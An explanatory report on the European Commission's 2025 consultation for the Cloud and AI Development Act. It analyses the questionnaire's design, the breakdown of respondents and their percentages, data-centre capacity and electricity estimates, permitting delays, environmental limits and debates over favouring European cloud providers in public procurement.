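# The European Commission's 2025 consultation on the Cloud and AI Development Act

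## What did the Commission ask, and who answered?

The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) is a regulation that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 3 June 2026. It would expand data-centre and cloud capacity in the EU and reduce dependence on cloud providers from outside Europe. In November 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were still considering the proposal, so it is not yet law. From 9 April to 3 July 2025, while it was still planning the proposal, the Commission asked the public what the act should contain.

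A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses, powers and cools computer servers. Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software on demand over a network. The rented machines are in data centres. *Cloud and AI development act* (Marcelin, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, divides cloud services into basic processing and storage, platforms with tools for customers to build their own applications, and finished applications such as office software.

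Large AI models need this machinery at several stages. Training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes a great deal of computing power in one place. Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a narrower job, and inference means running the finished model each time someone uses it. These later stages can take place in smaller centres nearer the user or on the user's own device, which is called edge computing. A simple model may need no cloud, as Marcelin points out, but a company that wants to train or run a large one must rent capacity or buy and maintain its own.

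The share of EU enterprises buying cloud services rose from 18% in 2014 to 53% in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanied the proposal. Most of the new business went to very large American providers, known as hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Between 2017 and 2021 their share of the European market rose from around half to two-thirds, while the combined share of European providers nearly halved.

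The act grew out of concern about Europe's economic position. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on EU competitiveness that stressed the need for more computing capacity, above all for AI. The same year Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to prepare the act in a mission letter setting out her duties. The letter also called for a single EU-wide cloud policy for public administrations. On 9 April 2025 the Commission opened the consultation and adopted its AI Continent Action Plan, which included the act and covered computing infrastructure, data, skills, the uptake of AI and simpler rules.

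### The call for evidence

The Commission consulted through two documents. One was a call for evidence, a short paper that sets out a problem and possible measures. Anyone can reply to such a paper in free text. The *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* is three pages long and describes two problems.

The first is a shortage of data centres. Developers struggle to get energy, water and land. Permits are slow and complicated, and procedures differ between member states. Construction requires a lot of capital, which keeps new companies out, and components can be hard to obtain. High energy prices hurt the sector's competitiveness, and existing centres cluster in the north-west of the EU, where further building would add to the strain on power and water. The Commission also thought the industry was making too little use of equipment that could save both.

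The second problem, in the Commission's view, was that the EU had no competitive home-based cloud offer large enough for "highly critical use cases with particularly high security needs". It said these uses were in the public sector and "various economic sectors" but was no more specific, so respondents had to guess whether a hospital's records or a ministry's email would count.

Three objectives followed:

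- to make the EU a leader in resource-efficient data processing, through research on matters such as cooling, power management and the links between data centres and energy networks;
- to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, by easing the obstacles above and possibly by subsidising centres that contribute strongly to innovation and sustainability;
- to ensure that a set of "narrowly defined" critical uses can run on highly secure cloud capacity located in the EU, and to help European companies supply it.

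The Commission wrote that the EU lagged behind the United States and China, but it gave no figure for the EU's existing capacity, the starting point for its tripling target. The Open Markets Institute (OMI), which campaigns against monopolies, reported in its response that a Commission workshop in June 2025 had made clear that nobody knew Europe's existing cloud capacity. It asked that providers be required to publish theirs. The Commission also described what was to be tripled in different ways. The call referred to data-centre capacity, the questionnaire to "AI-optimised" infrastructure, and *The future of EU cloud policy*, a set of Commission slides from June 2025, to data-processing capacity, which was to be "at least" tripled. These are different quantities, since much of what a data centre does has nothing to do with AI.

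Respondents also had no up-to-date figures on data centres' energy efficiency, according to a University of Amsterdam *Submission to the Public Consultation* dated 3 July 2025. The submission noted that EU law had required the Commission to report on this by 15 May.

The call then listed five options. Option 0 was the baseline, in which existing policies continue. Under option 1, the Commission would take only non-binding measures, such as issuing guidelines or setting up a network of member states to monitor national strategies. Option 2 was a directive, a type of EU law that requires governments to achieve a result but lets them choose how. Option 3 was a regulation, which applies directly and would set common measures across the EU. Option 4 would add an independent agency to such binding rules. The agency would enforce the rules consistently and manage the member states' joint investment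 in a European cloud infrastructure that they would develop and own.

These options differ mainly in legal force. None includes a permit deadline or a test for which providers count as European, so respondents were commenting on a general direction rather than a legal text. The Commission later drew up new options based on specific measures.

The Commission cited two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as its legal basis. Article 114 allows the EU to align national rules so that the internal market works, and the Commission argued that businesses and administrations across the Union need geographically balanced access to cloud services. Article 173(3), which concerns industrial competitiveness, was to cover the parts of the plan that encourage investment and innovation. The Commission also argued that member states acting alone would further concentrate data centres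 in a few places and fragment the rules.

### The questionnaire

Alongside the call, the Commission ran an online form with fixed questions in English, French and German. The European Commission's *Open Public consultation questionnaire* is 61 pages long in print, but no one had to answer all of it. Respondents first identified themselves, then saw questions written for their group, and finished with a common section on EU policy.

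The questions for each group were mostly practical. Data-centre operators stated their capacity in megawatts, their expansion plans and how long they needed to go from finding a site to opening. They also rated obstacles, including energy, permits, capital and skilled staff. Public authorities reported what kinds of data they kept in the cloud and whether any of their providers were subject to foreign laws that apply beyond their own country's borders. Investors stated the return they expected. Citizens rated their trust in providers from the EU, the United States and elsewhere. Most sections also had text boxes, many with room for 4,000 characters, and let respondents upload files.

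Some of the questions were carelessly drafted. Operators had to give their centres' mix of ordinary processors and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The answers listed 75% ordinary processors and 25% GPUs twice, in different word order, but left out the reverse, so an operator that had built mainly for AI, with three-quarters GPUs, had no accurate option. The construction time bands "3 - 5 years" and "5 - 7 years" both included a five-year project.

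Wording may have mattered more in the question on trust. Just before giving their ratings, citizens read a note explaining that foreign laws may require some non-EU providers to hand data to their home governments, even when the data is stored in the EU. The note describes a real legal risk, but placing it there probably lowered the ratings for foreign companies.

Many questions, including most of those on policy, used a scale from 1 to 5. For possible EU actions, 1 meant "not very relevant" and 5 meant "very relevant", so the scale measured priority. A respondent who thought a faster permit procedure would be harmful could give it the same 1 as someone who thought it harmless but minor, and could explain the difference only in a text box. Other policy questions, including those on public procurement, let respondents tick as many items on a list as they liked.

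### Dates and respondents

Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission consults on a Cloud and AI Development Act* (2025), a law-firm notice from April, and the Portuguese law firm VdA's *Future Legislative Initiative* (2025) both gave the consultation deadline as 4 June. The European Commission's *Have Your Say* (2025), the official consultation page, shows 3 July. The Green Web Foundation's *GWF Contribution to EU Cloud and AI Development consultation* (2025) is stamped as submitted on 24 June, so the form was still open after the earlier date. The Commission almost certainly extended the period from eight weeks to just over twelve, since separate firms are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

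Many replies seem to have come late. On the closing day, Kroet (2025), in *Companies warn Commission not to edge foreign providers out of EU cloud*, reported a little over 130 submissions, probably to the call for evidence alone. The European Commission's synopsis report, which summarises all the consultation work and was annexed to its impact assessment in June 2026, gives a final count of 436 responses, with 243 to the questionnaire and 193 to the call. Since an organisation could reply to both, there may be fewer separate respondents.

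EU citizens sent 33% of the responses, companies 28%, and associations and trade unions 18%. Academic and research institutions sent 9%, civil society and consumer organisations 7%, public authorities 4%, and non-EU citizens 2%.

The most responses came from Spain (78), followed by Germany (57) and France and Belgium (56 each). (The synopsis puts the French and Belgian shares at 10%, but 56 out of 436 is nearly 13%.) Belgium probably ranks high partly because trade associations have offices in Brussels. Nobody replied from Bulgaria, Croatia, Latvia or Malta. Another 43 responses came from outside the EU, including 25 from the United States and 10 from the United Kingdom.

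### Workshops, meetings and the Technopolis study

The Commission also gathered evidence outside the written consultation. The synopsis lists twelve workshops, seminars and roundtables between October 2024 and November 2025, including sessions with investors and with the chief executives of European cloud companies, and one on connecting data centres to the grid. American business had its own hearings, through the Information Technology Industry Council in May 2025 and the American Chamber of Commerce in October. No event on the list was specifically for environmental or consumer groups, but civil society organisations were among those the Commission met in more than 100 bilateral meetings. Officials also discussed the plan with member states and with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

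The Commission had also ordered an outside study in 2024, carried out by a consortium of six organisations led by Technopolis Group, a research consultancy. Technopolis Group's *Exploring the future of Cloud and AI in Europe* lists the study's aims: to quantify existing and future capacity for general cloud services and for AI, a figure missing from the call; to estimate energy and water needs; and to examine permits, grid constraints, access to finance and the practices that lock customers in to one supplier. The team held over 60 interviews, collected over 250 survey replies and ran workshops with over 100 participants.

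It then compared packages of policy measures against a baseline, first by estimating their costs and benefits in money and then by scoring them on several criteria. The consultants checked their assumptions in interviews, telephone surveys and a final workshop. Workshop participants confirmed nearly all of the assumptions. The exceptions were the effort that permits require and the figures for power usage effectiveness, a measure of how much of a data centre's energy goes on things other than computing. The European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026) came out on 11 August 2026, two months after the proposal, so the public could not consult the finished work while the Commission was drafting.

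The synopsis draws on all these activities, but most of its percentages come from the questionnaire. There is less public information about the interviews and meetings, so an outsider cannot easily tell how much influence they had.

### Reading the percentages

Respondents chose to take part, so the figures describe only the people and organisations that replied. The 96 EU citizens who completed the questionnaire had heard of a technical consultation and cared enough to spend time on it, so their views cannot be taken to represent those of the EU population. The companies that replied had money at stake, and likewise cannot be taken to represent companies in general.

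Several of the groups were also very small. The synopsis lists 13 public authorities that answered the questionnaire and gives their share as 0.4%, which is a misprint, since 13 out of 243 is about 5%. Among these authorities, 77% is 10 bodies and 23% is 3. Data-centre operators were 45% of the 66 companies, or about 30. The table shows how far one reply moves each group's result.

| Group in the questionnaire | Respondents | Effect of one reply, in percentage points |
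|---|---|---|
| EU citizens | 96 | 1.0 |
| Companies | 66 | 1.5 |
| Data-centre operators (among the companies) | about 30 | 3.3 |
| Small and medium-sized companies (among the companies) | 17 | 5.9 |
| Public authorities | 13 | 7.7 |

Few authorities replied to the call either. Authorities made up 4% of all 436 responses, or 16 to 19 bodies. If the Commission sorted both sets of replies the same way, only three to six authorities answered the call, and phrases in the synopsis such as "some authorities" and "other public authorities" may each refer to one or two bodies.

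The Commission counted only ratings of 4 or 5 as support on the scaled questions. By that measure, 23% of public authorities (three of 13) supported cutting the time needed for permits. The other ten may have given it a middling or low rating, or none at all, so the result is weak evidence of enthusiasm but doesn't show that any of them opposed the idea.

The tick-box results also need caution, because the synopsis shortens the wording of the questions. It reports that 77% of authorities supported a procurement criterion "ensuring sovereignty, autonomy, resilience and availability". The option those ten bodies ticked limited the criterion to "narrowly defined highly critical and strategic use cases", so they supported something much narrower than a rule for all public buying.

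The percentages also have different denominators. For some questions the Commission excluded respondents who gave no answer, but the operators' ratings of permit measures (83%, 93% and 97%) match 25, 28 and 29 out of all 30 operators. Citizens weigh heavily in the totals for all respondents because they filled in about 40% of the questionnaires, and most of them had no plans to build a data centre.

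## What did respondents say about permits, electricity and environmental limits?

The Commission's call for evidence did not give the EU's existing data-centre capacity, but the Commission published the figure with its proposal in June 2026. According to its impact assessment, the EU had about 12.4 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, so the target of tripling capacity is roughly 37 GW. Capacity here means the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw at full load.

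The consultants led by Technopolis Group, who produced the estimate, also projected that without a new law EU capacity would reach 28 GW by 2030, 34 GW by 2032 and 42 GW by 2036, tripling in 2034. The call for evidence allowed five to seven years for this. The target is a tenth above the projection for 2032 and a third above the projection for 2030, the date the Commission has since chosen. Even the consultants' high-growth scenario falls short of the target in 2030, at 33 GW.

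The consultants estimated demand at 15.3 GW in 2025, almost 3 GW above supply, and expected it to reach 37 GW in 2030 and 62 GW in 2036. If it grew at a steady rate from 2030 to 2036, it would reach about 57 GW in 2035, the year by which the Commission wants capacity to match need. All these estimates are rough. The demand figures depend on assumptions about companies' IT budgets. The supply figure comes mainly from an online directory of commercial sites, because no regulator keeps a full EU record, and it excludes data centres that companies run for their own use.

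### From capacity to electricity

Converting capacity into yearly electricity use takes three more numbers. One is utilisation, the average share of the capacity actually in use. Another is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a centre's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. The EU average was 1.29 in 2025, so cooling and other overheads added 29%. The last is the 8,760 hours in a year. The Commission's electricity forecasts for 2036 imply a utilisation of about 63%. For the tripled capacity, then:

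37.3 GW × 0.63 × 1.29 × 8,760 hours ≈ 266,000 gigawatt-hours, or 266 terawatt-hours (TWh)

The Commission's estimate for 2025 is 99 TWh. The same calculation for 12.4 GW gives only 88 TWh; the Commission's figure is probably higher because it also counts public-sector centres. The Commission says 99 TWh is roughly 3% of EU electricity generation, which would make 266 TWh about 8%. But it also says 340 TWh in 2036 would be around 13%, which would make 266 TWh about 10%. Both percentages can be right only if the EU generates less electricity in 2036 than it does now. That is unlikely while cars and heating are switching to electricity, so the 3% is probably too low.

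The calculation assumes that efficiency and utilisation stay at current levels. It leaves out water, the energy used to make chips and buildings, and companies' own server rooms. It also treats the EU as a single area, although the strain on the grid is local. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of all electricity in 2025, and the grid operator has in effect stopped accepting new ones in Dublin.

### Permits and grid connections

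Of the roughly 30 data-centre operators that answered the questionnaire, 80% planned to expand in the EU. They seem to have found permitting and access to energy about equally serious problems. Slow and complex permitting was an obstacle for 87%, and limited access to energy for 83%. The Commission's synopsis calls permitting "the primary challenge", but in a group of 30 the difference is one operator. When operators were asked separately what they consider when building or extending a centre, the most common answer was energy availability, at 91%, while 83% cited long approval times.

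Of those who answered, 57% said that opening a site took them three to five years on average, and another 13% said five to seven. Some replies to the call for evidence described longer waits for the grid alone, with one business association citing seven or eight years for access to the high-voltage transmission network and two operators citing up to a decade. These respondents had an interest in describing the problem as severe, but the European Commission gave similar figures in its impact assessment: three to five years in newer markets such as Italy and Spain, seven to ten in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, and delays of up to 13 years for some projects.

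Faster permits would do little to shorten these waits. Under a 2024 change to EU law, network operators must tell applicants within three months how they are treating a connection request, so the Commission attributes the long delays to congested grids rather than slow paperwork. It wants developers to be able to get every permit for a data centre in under 18 months by 2030, but a developer in Frankfurt who did so could still wait years for electricity. Some of the competition for sites and power is also speculative, since large cloud companies have bought land and reserved electricity without building anything.

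Permits are a real problem all the same. The average time to obtain them, together with the related energy authorisations, is more than 48 months, according to a Commission figure cited by Shamir and Negele (2025), in *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. National rules differ a good deal:

- Bulgaria's zoning rules have no suitable category for data centres.
- Poland requires different permits for different types of centre.
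- The Netherlands applies stricter rules around Amsterdam than elsewhere.
- Germany adds its own obligations on renewable energy and the reuse of waste heat, but lets developers pursue several permits in parallel.

France and some Spanish regions have tried to speed up permitting, France by designating sites in advance and the Spanish regions by declaring projects to be of strategic economic interest. The Commission's examples of the effects of delay include an Apple project at Athenry in Ireland, which the company abandoned, and a Google project in Luxembourg. In Luxembourg, local electricity generation also could not supply the site, and the plans came to include a new power line to Germany.

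### Who wanted faster permits?

The table shows the percentage of each group that rated each measure 4 or 5 out of 5 as a priority for the EU. The last column combines civil society organisations with academic and research institutions.

| Measure | Companies | Data-centre operators | Public authorities | EU citizens | Business associations and trade unions | Civil society and academia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
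| One-stop shop for permits | 59 | 83 | 46 | 43 | 56 | 15 |
| Less time to obtain permits | 71 | 93 | 23 | 38 | 60 | 21 |
| Fast-tracking of critical or strategic projects | 79 | 97 | 54 | 49 | 57 | 27 |
| Clear environmental requirements | 64 | 73 | 46 | 86 | 60 | 70 |
| Action on energy availability | 73 | 80 | 54 | 77 | 50 | 61 |
| Action on land availability | 47 | 47 | 23 | 65 | 47 | 52 |
| Funding for research on energy efficiency | 61 | 57 | 54 | 83 | 60 | 58 |
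| Tax incentives for sustainable technology | 70 | 73 | 54 | 67 | 60 | 39 |

The Commission concluded in the synopsis that there was "strong support by different respondent groups" for removing bottlenecks and for making data centres sustainable. On permits, only businesses showed strong support. Among all respondents, 45% supported a one-stop shop, a single office handling all of a project's permits, and 46% supported shorter permit times. A 55% majority supported fast-tracking, but the question limited it to critical or strategic projects.

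The figures for companies include data centre operators, whose support raises them considerably. If the percentages cover all 66 companies, about 39% of those that do not run data centres backed a one-stop shop, a smaller share than among citizens. On the same assumption, about 53% backed shorter permit times and 64% backed fast-tracking. Small and medium-sized companies were also less supportive than companies as a whole, with 41% backing the one-stop shop.

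Few public authorities gave priority to shorter permit times, perhaps because they would have to meet any new deadlines, but the group is tiny. The result for civil society and academia is harder to attribute to chance. All the percentages in that column are consistent with a group of 33, in which five respondents would have backed the one-stop shop, seven shorter permit times and nine fast-tracking.

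The Commission is on firmer ground with sustainability. Clear environmental requirements won 72% of all respondents, including most operators and most civil society and academic bodies. They may not have wanted the same thing, however. An operator tired of dealing with 27 sets of national rules can ask for clear requirements, and so can an environmental group that wants strict ones. Tax incentives divided them, with 73% of operators in favour and 39% of civil society and academic bodies. (The impact assessment gives 39% for large companies as well, which cannot be squared with the 70% for all companies in the synopsis. Someone at the Commission may have copied the wrong column.)

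None of the eight measures would limit how much electricity or water data centres may use. Respondents who wanted a limit had to write that in themselves.

### The case for building faster

The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), which represents European and global operators, strongly supported tripling capacity by 2030, the early end of the Commission's range. It argued that its members' centres support AI and keep data under European control. By its own count, colocation centres, where customers install their own machines in rented space, contributed €30 billion to GDP in 2023 and will contribute €83.8 billion by 2030. The industry's rapid growth is a reason to plan for it, but these figures do not measure how much of that growth depends on permit reform. EUDCA (2026) welcomed the proposal within two days of its publication.

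Technology companies made similar requests. CCIA Europe (2025), the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, put faster permitting first and changes to zoning rules second among its twelve recommendations. Other companies and associations asked for EU guidelines on zoning and quicker authorisation for sustainable projects. Investors said simpler procedures would make the sector more attractive to them.

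There is independent evidence of a shortage. Asking prices for small colocation leases in Europe have risen by 51% since 2022, and only 7.4% of the space in the main markets is vacant, a record low. Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, has warned that a lack of data centres could hold back AI in Europe. A tight market is a good argument for more capacity somewhere, but developers also wait longest for a grid connection in the main markets.

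### What kind of capacity?

Shamir and Negele, writing for RAND Europe, a non-profit research organisation, doubted that tripling capacity was the right goal. They argued that a target in megawatts could lead to a lot of building that does little for AI. The Technopolis consultants estimated that only about 12% of the EU's capacity in 2025, or some 1.5 GW, was fit for dense AI workloads. Shamir and Negele proposed instead to measure how many calculations AI machines can perform each second, and to aim for 10% of the world total by 2028 and 15% by 2030. They put the EU's current share at 4.8%, against 74.4% for the United States and 14.1% for China. They acknowledge that the underlying data cover only a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact shares are uncertain.

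A goal of 15%, close to the EU's share of world GDP, would require far more building than the Commission had in mind. Shamir and Negele estimate that reaching 10% in 2028 would take about 18 GW, more than all the capacity the EU had in 2025 and twelve times the part fit for dense AI work. They also cite a RAND forecast of 327 GW of AI data-centre demand worldwide in 2030. Fifteen per cent of that is 49 GW, and ordinary cloud services would need additional capacity.

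They emphasized inference because European companies will need it to use AI at all, even if more efficient methods make training cheaper. They would put inference near users. Training does not need a quick connection to the customer, so they would encourage it in "special compute zones" where electricity is plentiful, such as in the Nordic countries and France. Prices support the choice of the Nordic countries, as industrial electricity cost about €0.10 per kilowatt-hour in Finland and €0.12 in Sweden in 2025, compared with €0.28 in Germany and €0.30 in Ireland.

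A single authority within EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, would decide on projects inside a zone within a fixed time, such as 120 days. If it missed the deadline, a project that met the technical and environmental criteria would be approved automatically. In return, companies would have to make security commitments. Member states would join voluntarily, because planning remains a national and local power.

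This plan has the advantage of starting from where electricity is available, which a general cut in permit times does not. Its main weakness is automatic approval, which would depend entirely on criteria written in advance. If the authority were short of staff, large sites could go ahead without being properly examined. The Commission has kept to a target for total capacity, on the grounds that data centres need much the same things whatever they are used for.

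### The case for limits

Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, complained in her submission about missing energy figures. An overdue Commission report was meant to assess whether the data-centre sector could move to net-zero emissions, drawing for the first time on data that operators must report under EU law. Irion (2025) recalled in *Public consultation on the legislative proposal* that the Commission had set a goal in 2020 of climate-neutral data centres by 2030. Without the report, respondents had no official way to judge whether tripling capacity was compatible with that goal.

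The impact assessment filled only part of the gap, eleven months after the consultation closed. It contains estimates of electricity use and emissions, but the consultants used the online directory and figures reported for the hyperscalers to assess efficiency. The Commission wrote that it lacked harmonised EU-wide data on effects such as water use, refrigerant leaks and the emissions from making equipment.

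Irion mainly argued that policymakers were treating efficiency as if it were sustainability. PUE measures only the overhead, which is the electricity a data centre uses for things other than computing, such as cooling. A centre with a perfect score of 1 would use 22% less electricity than an average one with the same computing load, a useful saving but small compared with a tripling of capacity. In the European Commission's own modelling, the policy option that adds the most capacity lowers average PUE to 1.12 by 2036, compared with 1.23 if nothing changes, but electricity use that year is 408 TWh instead of 314.

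Irion would call a data centre sustainable only if it ran around the clock on fossil-free power from new, local sources, and the public could verify this. Buying renewable energy certificates would not be enough, because they do not guarantee that the centre itself uses renewable power. The proposal would require every new centre to meet this standard and would set binding rules on water, equipment and electronic waste.

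The insistence on new sources reflects a worry that if data centres use the power from each new wind farm as it opens, the rest of the economy will keep burning fossil fuels. Irion quoted Hannah Daly, a professor who has studied Irish data centres, who compared this to walking up a down escalator. The worry seems justified, given the Commission's figures. The Commission expects a unit of EU electricity to cause about a third less carbon dioxide in 2036 than now, but without new measures, data centres' yearly emissions would still double, from about 25 million tonnes to 50 million. It concluded that this increase is incompatible with the EU's long-term climate goals.

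Some citizens went further than Irion in their replies to the call for evidence. They opposed expansion itself and asked for binding limits on the resources data centres consume, not just efficiency improvements. However, a cap could lead European companies to rent computing capacity abroad. The electricity use and emissions would then move abroad too, and the EU would depend more on foreign infrastructure, contrary to the Commission's aim. Irion's standard has a similar but milder problem, because few sites have new, local, round-the-clock renewable power.

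A cap makes more sense as a way to protect other users of the same grid or river. Data centres account for only about 0.04% of the fresh water that the EU draws each year, but one megawatt of capacity with evaporative cooling can use up to 25.5 million litres annually, which matters in a dry region. In Ireland, housing developers have complained of growing delays in electricity connections. Households can also end up paying part of the cost of new power lines through network charges. The Commission acknowledged that risk but did not estimate how faster building would affect consumers' electricity prices, because that would have required too many assumptions it could not check.

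## Did respondents want the act to favour European cloud providers?

Many European providers and most of the citizens who answered wanted some form of European preference. American providers and parts of German industry opposed it, and public authorities were divided. Tripling data-centre capacity would not by itself make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies, since they could own or rent much of the new space. The Finnish government made this point in a reply that Marcelin cites, and wanted action so that the benefits would not "primarily flow to actors outside the EU".

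### The worry about foreign law

A cloud provider has to obey the law of its home country, even when its servers are elsewhere. The usual example is the US CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). If a Spanish ministry keeps its files in an American company's data centre in Madrid, an American court may be able to order the company to hand them over. A government could also use sanctions or export controls to stop its companies from serving a foreign customer. Several citizens asked for a guarantee that nobody outside the EU could cut off essential public services in this way.

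These risks need different protections. If the ministry encrypts its files and keeps the key, the company can hand over only scrambled data, but encryption doesn't keep a service running.

The law firm CMS thinks the debate has oversimplified the danger. CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* argues that CLOUD Act demands have legal limits, that other countries have similar powers, and that European ownership does not remove all exposure. These are fair points about data requests, but less reassuring about an order to stop a service. The Commission's synopsis gives no figures on how often either happens.

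### How dependent were the respondents?

Nine of the 13 public authorities that answered the questionnaire (69%) had providers subject to non-EU laws that apply abroad. The question covered "any" of their providers, so an authority with one minor American contract counted the same as one that ran everything on American servers. Six of the 13 kept sensitive information in the cloud, but the European Commission did not report how much of it was with foreign providers.

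When asked who could supply the AI computing services they needed, 48% of those who answered named only hyperscalers and 3% named only European providers. The question went to the roughly 37 companies that use cloud or AI services, so the 3% is probably one company. The synopsis does not explain the other half of the answers, which may include companies that named several kinds of supplier, including European ones. The result is good evidence that hyperscalers have a special position in AI, but little evidence about email or file storage, where a ministry may have more choice.

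European providers hold about 15% of the European market for cloud and AI computing, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. In the consultation, 87% of cloud users called the location of their data a priority, but an American company can meet that demand by building a data centre in Frankfurt. Of those who answered, 82% were concerned about providers with headquarters in a country that poses "specific cybersecurity threats to the EU", and some of them may have been thinking of China.

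### Should a provider's headquarters matter?

Dassault Systèmes, a French software company, argued that a sovereign cloud provider should have its headquarters in the EU. Several other European companies also wanted EU ownership, immunity from foreign law and the ability to operate independently. Some wanted the requirements to vary with how critical the use was.

A headquarters test is easy to apply and deals with the most direct source of foreign control, but it is crude because a European company may have a large American subsidiary or depend on American software.

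Microsoft wanted customers to choose providers by "objective and risk-based criteria" such as security and transparency, as Kroet reported for Euronews. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), a global trade association, warned that rules on ownership or location would make it harder for European organisations to use the best technology. It said many of these organisations chose foreign providers for performance, cost or features that some European vendors lacked. Microsoft and BSA's members had sales to protect, but some German associations had similar concerns. Eco, which represents the internet industry, opposed excluding international providers on geography alone, and the digital association Bitkom stressed freedom of choice.

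BSA's argument about quality is persuasive for ordinary uses, but for a few critical ones a government might reasonably accept a more expensive or less capable service in return for more control. The Commission had proposed action only for "narrowly defined" critical uses, so some respondents were opposing a broader rule than the one in the call for evidence. But the uses that respondents suggested included defence programmes, public administration and critical infrastructure, which together cover a broad range.

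The US FedRAMP programme is a working model for technical criteria. It sets rules on matters such as encryption, incident response and physical security for cloud services sold to federal agencies. It is an imperfect model for Europe because the largest providers are under American jurisdiction, so the US government has less reason than European governments to worry about foreign states giving them orders.

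Hyperscalers also offer "sovereign" regional versions of their services. The EU Institute for Security Studies, whose work Marcelin cites, found that these could meet several sovereignty requirements but would not fully remove the risk of outside interference. Italy allows hyperscalers to take part in hybrid services even for its most critical public data, subject to conditions on encryption and operations. That compromise is sensible where secrecy is the main concern, but less convincing for a service that has to keep running after a dispute with the US government.

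### Using public money to build European supply

Sopra Steria, a French digital services company, wanted governments to use their purchasing to help competitive European providers emerge. France and Germany recommended the same in a text that the French presidency published in November 2025, after the consultation had closed. Telecom operators, which sell cloud services themselves, used Connect Europe's *Input to the Call for Evidence* to ask for targets for the uptake of European cloud services in public procurement.

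The argument for a government purchasing target is that large customers avoid European providers because the providers lack scale, which keeps them from growing. Government orders could give the providers enough scale to attract those customers. But a target guarantees sales whether or not the services improve, and taxpayers bear the extra cost if they don't.

Open Future (2025), a think tank, wanted public buyers to prioritise open, interoperable and sovereign infrastructure, including "digital commons" that communities maintain. Its aim was broader than helping European companies win contracts.

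The authorities that would do the buying mostly asked for practical help. The table gives the percentage of each group that supported each measure.

| Measure | Companies | Public authorities | EU citizens | Business associations and trade unions | Civil society and academia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines with standard criteria for buying cloud services | 50 | 85 | 61 | 20 | 55 |
| Standard wording and requirements for tenders | 38 | 54 | 36 | 20 | 30 |
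| Guidelines on common criteria for awarding contracts | 32 | 69 | 26 | 17 | 39 |
| A criterion for added value and innovation | 27 | 23 | 30 | 33 | 18 |
| Better skills and capabilities | 32 | 69 | 41 | 40 | 21 |
| A marketplace for cloud and AI services | 26 | 62 | 31 | 20 | 27 |
| Support for an open-source software ecosystem | 62 | 31 | 92 | 73 | 60 |

Eleven of the 13 authorities wanted guidelines with standard criteria, but only three wanted a criterion for added value and innovation. Some public bodies that replied to the call for evidence warned against obligations that might limit their flexibility or conflict with EU procurement principles.

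Another approach would be to limit the hyperscalers' market power. *Cloud & AI Development Act*, the Open Markets Institute's submission to the consultation, describes the dominance of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the biggest obstacle to European cloud development. Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, supported naming large technology companies as "gatekeepers" for their cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts extra duties on dominant platforms. Eight of the 13 authorities called customers' fear of getting stuck with one supplier a challenge, which gives this approach some support. Rules based on market power would also avoid favouring providers by nationality, but they would do little to reduce customers' exposure to foreign law unless those customers then moved to European providers.

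### What did the 2022 court ruling allow?

Microsoft also objected that discrimination against non-EU companies would break the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members open many public contracts to one another's companies. Marcelin countered by citing a ruling by the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, on a contract for the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna.

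In one tender, the EU supercomputing body EuroHPC gave up to 15 of 120 points for "EU Added Value", which covered a bidder's contribution to Europe's digital supply chain, its use of European technology and its collaboration with the project. Lenovo's Belgian company lost the tender and sued. The General Court upheld the criterion in *Lenovo Global Technology Belgium BV v European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (2022). It found that the criterion was linked to the purpose of the contract, which was partly to strengthen European supercomputing, and that the tender documents had stated it openly.

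The criterion for EU added value had not changed the ranking. Lenovo came third with 100.74 points, behind the winner with 116.38 and the other finalist with 106.89. Without the points for EU added value, Lenovo would have scored 90.74, the winner 102.38 and the other finalist 96.39. The judges also noted that an American company had won a related contract in Finland under the same rules.

The ruling therefore supports giving bidders some credit for contributing to European technology. It gives much less support to requiring a European headquarters, which would have excluded the winning American bidder. The ruling also concerned an EU body's own purchase. A town hall buying office software would find it harder to argue that the purchase was partly meant to strengthen European industry.

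The judges did not answer Microsoft's objection either. They did not examine whether the criterion complied with WTO agreements, because EU courts do not normally test EU measures against those agreements and Lenovo had given no reason for an exception. A trading partner could still complain through the WTO. The procurement agreement has exceptions for security and public order, which would fit a short list of critical uses better than a general purchasing target. EuroHPC has continued to use the criterion, giving it a weighting of 16 in its contract for the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany.

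### What did the questionnaire results show?

The Commission brought together four answers about foreign access to data and dependence on foreign suppliers. These are again percentages of each group.

| Measure | Companies | Public authorities | EU citizens | Business associations and trade unions | Civil society and academia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criterion ensuring sovereignty, autonomy, resilience and availability | 45 | 77 | 63 | 23 | 52 |
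| Criteria to identify highly critical uses narrowly | 30 | 62 | 48 | 20 | 52 |
| International cooperation with other countries on these risks | 45 | 69 | 40 | 70 | 27 |
| Criteria to distinguish countries by the threat they pose | 29 | 54 | 44 | 27 | 24 |

The sharpest contrast was between citizens and the group of business associations and trade unions. Among citizens, 63% chose a sovereignty criterion and 40% chose international cooperation. Among the roughly 30 business associations and trade unions, 23% (about seven) chose the criterion and 70% (about 21) chose cooperation. Respondents could choose both, because the options came from separate questions in the European Commission's form and each question allowed several answers. At least six of the 13 authorities must have done so.

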